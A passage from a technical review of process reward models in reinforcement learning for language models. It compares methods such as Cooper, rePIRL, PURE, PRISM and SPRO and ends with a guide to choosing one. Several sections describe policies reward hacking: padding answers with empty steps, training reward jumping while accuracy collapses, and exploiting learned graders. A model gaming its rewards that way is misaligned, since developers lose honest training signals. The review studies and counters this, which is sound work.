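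Hong and colleagues compared VerifyRM with and without updates on five maths benchmarks. These averages are recalculated from the benchmark scores:

| Reward for the policy | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify's labels | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| VerifyRM, fixed | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| VerifyRM, updated | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper reports 38.9% for the fixed model on Qwen, which doesn't match the model's five scores, so the collapse was worse than the text suggests. Around step 120 of that run, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 and accuracy began to fall. VerifyRM had judged 89% of benchmark responses correctly before training, but the policy still collapsed.

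In PRIME's comparison of fixed and updated PRMs, the policy also received verified rewards. Cooper's policy received none directly, so its results are stronger evidence that updating can prevent collapse, although they concern an outcome model. VerifyRM's benchmark accuracy stayed within half a point of 89.7%, so the updates did not make it noticeably better at judging ordinary responses.

Cooper scored only 0.5 points higher on each model than simply using Math-Verify's labels. A policy can learn to write its answers in the format the checker accepts, so the checker's low recall is probably less harmful in training than on a benchmark of many models' responses. Cooper also adds a reward model as large as the policy and about 6% more generated text. It makes most sense when correct answers take many forms and a format instruction doesn't solve the problem.

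### Learning from expert solutions

rePIRL, by Wu and colleagues, updates the PRM and the policy in turn, as PRIME does, but the PRM learns from a stronger model's solutions. The method comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. It assumes that the expert writes a solution $\tau$ with probability $e^{r_\phi(\tau)}/Z$, where $r_\phi(\tau)$ is the PRM's score and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{r_\phi}$ over all possible solutions. Making the expert's solutions as likely as possible means maximising their average score minus $\log Z$.

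Nobody can add up all possible solutions, so rePIRL estimates $Z$ from the policy's rollouts. It divides each rollout's term by the probability that the policy would write it, which gives the objective

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{expert}}\bigl[r_\phi(\tau)\bigr] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{e^{r_\phi(\tau)}}{\pi_\theta(\tau)}\right]$$

The fraction is the *importance weight*, $w(\tau)$. The gradient raises the scores of expert solutions and lowers the score of each policy rollout in proportion to its weight. If two rollouts have the same score but the policy writes them with probabilities 0.20 and 0.05, the second gets four times the weight, because it represents more solutions that the policy did not sample.

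These weights become extreme for long responses. If two rollouts of several hundred tokens have log-probabilities of −100 and −110 and similar scores, the second gets about 22,000 times the weight of the first. Wu and colleagues normalise the weights within each batch, which avoids numerical overflow but still lets a few rollouts dominate. They report that the weighted version beat one that took extra policy updates instead, but they don't report results for a version with equal weights.

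In practice, only failed rollouts get these weights, because the policy's correct responses are added to the expert data. Much of the maths gain depended on adding them. The loss also uses the average reward per token instead of the total, to reduce reward hacking.

For each of 7,000 problems per subject, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote four expert solutions. The table compares the resulting policies with RLOO on outcome rewards alone:

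| Policy | Subject | RLOO | rePIRL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Maths | 31.7% | 33.5% | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Coding | 24.1% | 27.7% | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | Maths | 38.4% | 41.6% | +3.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Coding | 35.5% | 39.8% | +4.3 |

The paper's text gives the first gain as 2.8 points, which matches the lower set of RLOO scores in another of its tables. Two AIME problems account for 1.3 of the 1.8 points. When scores on the maths tests were averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem, the gains shrank to 0.7 points on the smaller model and 1.2 on the larger.

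RLOO had no expert solutions, so the difference in results could come from the extra data alone. Wu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the expert solutions before running RLOO, and the result was worse than RLOO alone in all four cases. The expert data therefore helped only through the PRM, at least for these small models and short runs.

Wu and colleagues also reused the finished PRM from the 4-billion-parameter run. They froze it and used it to train a fresh copy of the base model on another maths dataset, without outcome labels. The new policy did about as well as one trained with verified rewards, although training needed a penalty for badly formatted answers to limit hacking. The PRM had originally trained alongside a policy that started from the same base model, so it had probably already seen similar text at each stage of learning, which may explain why it worked despite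 being fixed.

rePIRL took 13.3 hours to train the smaller model on maths, compared with 9 for RLOO, and the expert solutions require additional resources. It is worth considering when good solutions from a stronger model are already available, and its advantage looks most solid in coding.

### Scoring a response by its worst step

A developer with a good PRM may prefer to keep it fixed and change how its scores become rewards. The usual sum creates a problem that no update can fix, because any extra step with a positive score raises the total. PURE, by Cheng and colleagues, uses the lowest step score instead. If the steps of a response score $r_1, \dots, r_n$, then for any additional step

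$$\min(r_1, \dots, r_n, r_{n+1}) \le \min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

so padding can lower the reward or leave it unchanged but never raise it. The padded response described earlier, whose many empty steps brought its total to 146.42, would have scored about 0.12.

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero. The earlier steps share the blame because they led to the mistake. To get this credit from ordinary training code, Cheng and colleagues rescale each step's reward:

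$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full reward and the others get nothing, so the usual sum over the remaining steps gives the right credit.

The experiments used $T = 0.1$, which only approximates the minimum, so padding still earns a small reward. A one-step response that scores 0.5 rises to 0.507 if the policy adds a step that scores 0.9, and to 0.76 if it adds a hundred such steps. The total can't exceed the best step's score, whereas a plain sum would reach 90.5 in the second case.

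Taking the minimum also favours short responses. Suppose every step has a 10% chance of scoring 0.5 and otherwise scores 0.9. The average minimum is 0.82 for a two-step response and 0.64 for a ten-step response, although the steps are equally good. This is consistent with the one-step and empty responses that Cheng and colleagues saw later in training. In a blog post on the method, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that they decided against multiplying the step scores, another common choice, because the product can't handle negative scores and shrinks towards zero in long responses.

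The choice of this rule would matter even if the scores were perfect. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) describes a small model trained to find minimal sets of features, with an exact program computing its process reward. The reward put more weight on including every necessary feature than on leaving out unnecessary ones. Within 25 steps, the reward rose slightly while the share of exactly minimal answers fell from 58% to 33%. The remedy was to penalize every unnecessary feature.

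Length penalties can also interact badly with step rewards. In *ExpRL* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with step rewards and a length limit ended up writing many responses with one marked step or none. A related model trained without the limit kept a much wider range in the number of marked steps.

PURE's best policy averaged 53.3% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 48.9% for PRIME's published model. All of that lead comes from AMC, where PURE scored 82.5% and PRIME 57.8%. On the other four benchmarks, PRIME averaged 46.7% and PURE 46.0%. The two AMC scores seem to come from different tests. PURE's version has 40 problems, and no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 57.8%, but 48 correct out of the 83 problems in PRIME's version does.

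PURE reached its results with much less data than PRIME. It trained on about 8,000 problems, only a tenth of them with known answers, and had no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. PRIME used about 150,000 problems and 230,000 fine-tuning examples. However, Cheng and colleagues report each policy's best saved checkpoint, which inflates the scores.

The comparison with their own outcome-only runs is fairer:

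| Base model | Verified rewards on all problems | Fixed PRM, verified rewards on a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Without AMC, the gains are 3.5, 0.6 and 3.4 points. The runs with a PRM also reached the same MATH-500 accuracy in about 30% of the training steps.

PURE depends on a strong PRM, here one trained on human step labels, and on runs short enough for that PRM to stay useful. The longest PURE run had 1,000 steps. PURE is the best-supported option here when few problems have known answers. Cheng and colleagues regard alternating PRM and policy training as essential future work.

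### Training a fixed PRM to make fewer harmful errors

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* introduces PRISM, a method that addresses a PRM's tendency to accept wrong steps. The paper attributes this tendency partly to unbalanced labels. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of complete solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first mistake.

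Accepting a wrong step does more harm than rejecting a right one, since a policy learns to repeat whatever earns reward. Suppose 30% of candidates are correct, and the PRM wrongly accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of the bad ones and rejects a fraction $\beta$ of the good ones. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is

$$\frac{0.3\,(1-\beta)}{0.3\,(1-\beta) + 0.7\,\alpha}$$

With no wrong acceptances this is 100%, however many good candidates the PRM rejects.

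PRISM trains the PRM on pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect next step for the same partial solution. It creates more pairs by using a later step from the same solution as the incorrect one, because that step would be premature. For example, giving the roots of a quadratic equation before factorising it counts as an incorrect step. This expanded about 26,000 pairs to 220,000 without new human labels. Training moved from easy pairs to harder ones.

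On PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement, the share of incorrect steps that were accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps that were rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. If these rates applied in the example above, the share of accepted candidates that are correct would rise from 37% to 44%.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained with GRPO scored 31.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when the original PRM supplied the rewards, and 42.5% when PRISM did. Using PRISM instead of the original PRM also raised the MATH-500 score from 14.2% to 15.8%, but slightly lowered scores on two harder benchmarks. The paper gives no score for the untrained policy or for training with outcome rewards. Hong and colleagues measured an untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at 54.6% on MATH-500, so if the policy here was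 a similar model, training with either PRM made it much worse.

PRISM therefore gives a better starting point for developers who have step labels and must use a fixed PRM. It doesn't adapt as the policy changes, so they would still need verified rewards and checks for staleness.

### Using the policy's own probabilities

SPRO, from *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, uses the log ratio of the policy's probability to the SFT model's as the process reward. It therefore needs no PRM, and the reward changes automatically with the policy. To make this work, SPRO corrects PRIME's advantage in two ways.

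In the theory behind the method, each log ratio combines the token's reward with the change in the value of the partial solution. Adding up the ratios makes the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{t} r_j + V(s_{t+1}) = V(s_0) + \sum_{j=0}^{t} \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)}$$

The left side is the reward so far plus the value of what remains, and SPRO uses the sum on the right as the score at position $t$. SPRO can ignore $V(s_0)$, the value of the problem before any of the solution is written, because it is the same for all rollouts.

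The other correction subtracts the average score at the same position, counting only rollouts that have reached it. Suppose three rollouts have these running sums:

| Position | Rollout A | Rollout B | Rollout C | Average | Advantages of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.000 | +0.020, 0.000, −0.020 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.013 | +0.017, +0.017, −0.033 |
| 3 | −0.01 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.013 | −0.023, +0.047, −0.023 |
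| 4 | (ended) | (ended) | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.000 for C |

Rollout C gains nothing by continuing alone. But the comparison is crude, because token 200 may be in the set-up of one solution and the final calculation of another.

The argument that the policy's probabilities give more accurate rewards than a trained PRM is circular, because it assumes that the policy is nearly optimal. The supporting proposition shows only that any language model is optimal for *some* reward function, which may be unrelated to correctness. The SPRO paper does not measure how well the policy's scores separate right steps from wrong ones. In its experiments, training collapsed when the policy's log ratio was used with PRIME's grouping, but not when PRIME's trained PRM was used.

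The mathematics gives another reason for doubt. For a fixed partial solution, the earlier log ratios don't depend on the next token, so they act as a baseline and average out. What remains is the token's own log ratio, and its average effect on the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] = \beta\,\nabla_\theta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

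This is the gradient of the usual KL penalty with the sign reversed. So on average, SPRO's process term pushes the policy further from the SFT model in whatever direction it has already moved, and all the information about correctness comes from the outcome term. The derivation applies to the first gradient step on each batch, before clipping takes effect. A run with a reversed KL penalty and no running sums would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't include one.

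SPRO still performed well. Its highest average accuracy on six test sets was 38.6%, against 34.2% for GRPO and 36.0% for PRIME. The paper reports the 4.4-point gain over GRPO as a relative improvement of 12.9%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the lead was 1.4 points. SPRO's maths responses were also about 29% shorter than GRPO's, so each training step took less time. SPRO suits developers who want to try process-style rewards but lack the GPU memory for a PRM, provided that they keep the outcome reward and both corrections.

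### Training on outcome rewards alone

The simplest way to avoid an outdated reward model is to train without one, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how the R1 project developed, the team tried PRMs early on but gave them up, partly because it is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The team also concluded that policies would inevitably hack process rewards that came from a model, and that such a model would need its own retraining pipeline.

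Some of these objections don't apply to PRIME, which needs no definition of a step and already retrains the PRM in its loop. DeepSeek published its report shortly before the PRIME paper, so DeepSeek's experience is evidence more against conventional PRMs than against joint updating. The objection about hacking still applies, because PRIME's advantage includes a learned score.

According to the post-training survey by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek did use learned preference models for helpfulness and safety in R1's final stage, after earlier stages had established its reasoning with rule-based rewards. Even then, the team saw the policy exploit the helpfulness model, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) links to worse performance on complex reasoning.

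Scale is another reason to keep the loop simple. R1-Zero's training took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU hours. A PRM would have added about 60,000 more if the lower of the PRIME overheads measured so far, 1.6 times per step, held for a model of that size.

Other developers of reasoning models and agents have relied on outcome rewards. Cheng and colleagues cite Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI, as another success with verifiable rewards. *QUEST* (2026) uses outcome rewards for research agents, whose rollouts are so long that the agent condenses its notes several times. It computes one reward from the full response and assigns it to every session between condensations. Outcome-only training can therefore work for very long rollouts, though these reports don't show that it is the most efficient choice.

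### Tasks without a checker

PRIME, Cooper and rePIRL all depend on a checker for outcomes. For open-ended tasks such as writing, developers often have a model grade responses against a *rubric*, a list of written criteria. A rubric can also become less useful as the policy improves.

Two recent methods update the grader in separate phases. *EvoRS* (2026) reviews the whole reward system after a set number of policy updates, using the policy's latest responses, and keeps it fixed in between. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches from training the policy to improving the rubrics when the responses to each prompt keep getting nearly identical rewards, and switches back when the rubrics stop improving. Both methods avoid changing the reward at every step, but the policy can increasingly exploit a flaw in the grader until the next update.

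A few examples with trusted labels can keep the grader accurate on the rest. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains a policy to write critiques and uses a second model, the grader, to score them. At each iteration, the grader trains on one subset of the data, then scores the critiques in the remainder. Updating before scoring is safe here because the grader never scores an example whose label it has just learned.

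The main danger is that the grader and the policy adapt to each other. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that without some outside reference, the two can settle on shared shortcuts. Developers of open-ended systems should therefore keep a human-graded sample and not train either model on it.

### Choosing a method

The numerical thresholds below are judgements.

1. **Check the verifier by hand.** Take 100 responses that it accepted and 100 that it rejected, all from the current policy. If more than about 5 of the accepted ones are wrong, fix the verifier first, because the methods that train on its labels inherit these errors. If more than about 20 of the rejected ones are right, try a stricter answer format, then consider updating an outcome model as Cooper does. If no verifier is possible, use a rubric and review it periodically.

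2. **Look at how long the responses are.** For single maths or coding solutions of up to one or two thousand tokens, start with outcome rewards alone, since PRIME's advantage there has been inconsistent. For agents that take many separate actions, rewards for whole steps are more promising. iStar's results on WebShop support this, and so does *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models for medical reasoning from evidence. Its step-level rewards raised the accuracy of two small models by about 9 points, while adding one process score for the whole episode to the outcome reward helped less reliably.

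3. **Measure how far the policy moves.** Run outcome-only training for about 100 iterations and score the rollouts with a fixed PRM along the way. If the PRM's paired accuracy stays within about 5 points of its starting value, a fixed PRM with worst-step scoring may be enough for a run of similar length. If it falls further, choose joint updating or no PRM. Repeat the check in longer runs, because a stable start doesn't guarantee a stable finish.

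4. **Identify the limiting resource.** Compare any method with outcome-only training that has the same number of GPU hours.

| What is scarce | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| GPU hours | Outcome rewards, with spare time spent on more rollouts per problem |
| GPU memory | Outcome rewards, or SPRO with both corrections |
| Problems with known answers | A strong fixed PRM with worst-step scoring, plus verified rewards where answers exist |
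| Rollouts, because the environment or tests are slow | Joint updating |
| Correct rollouts, although a stronger model's solutions are available | rePIRL |
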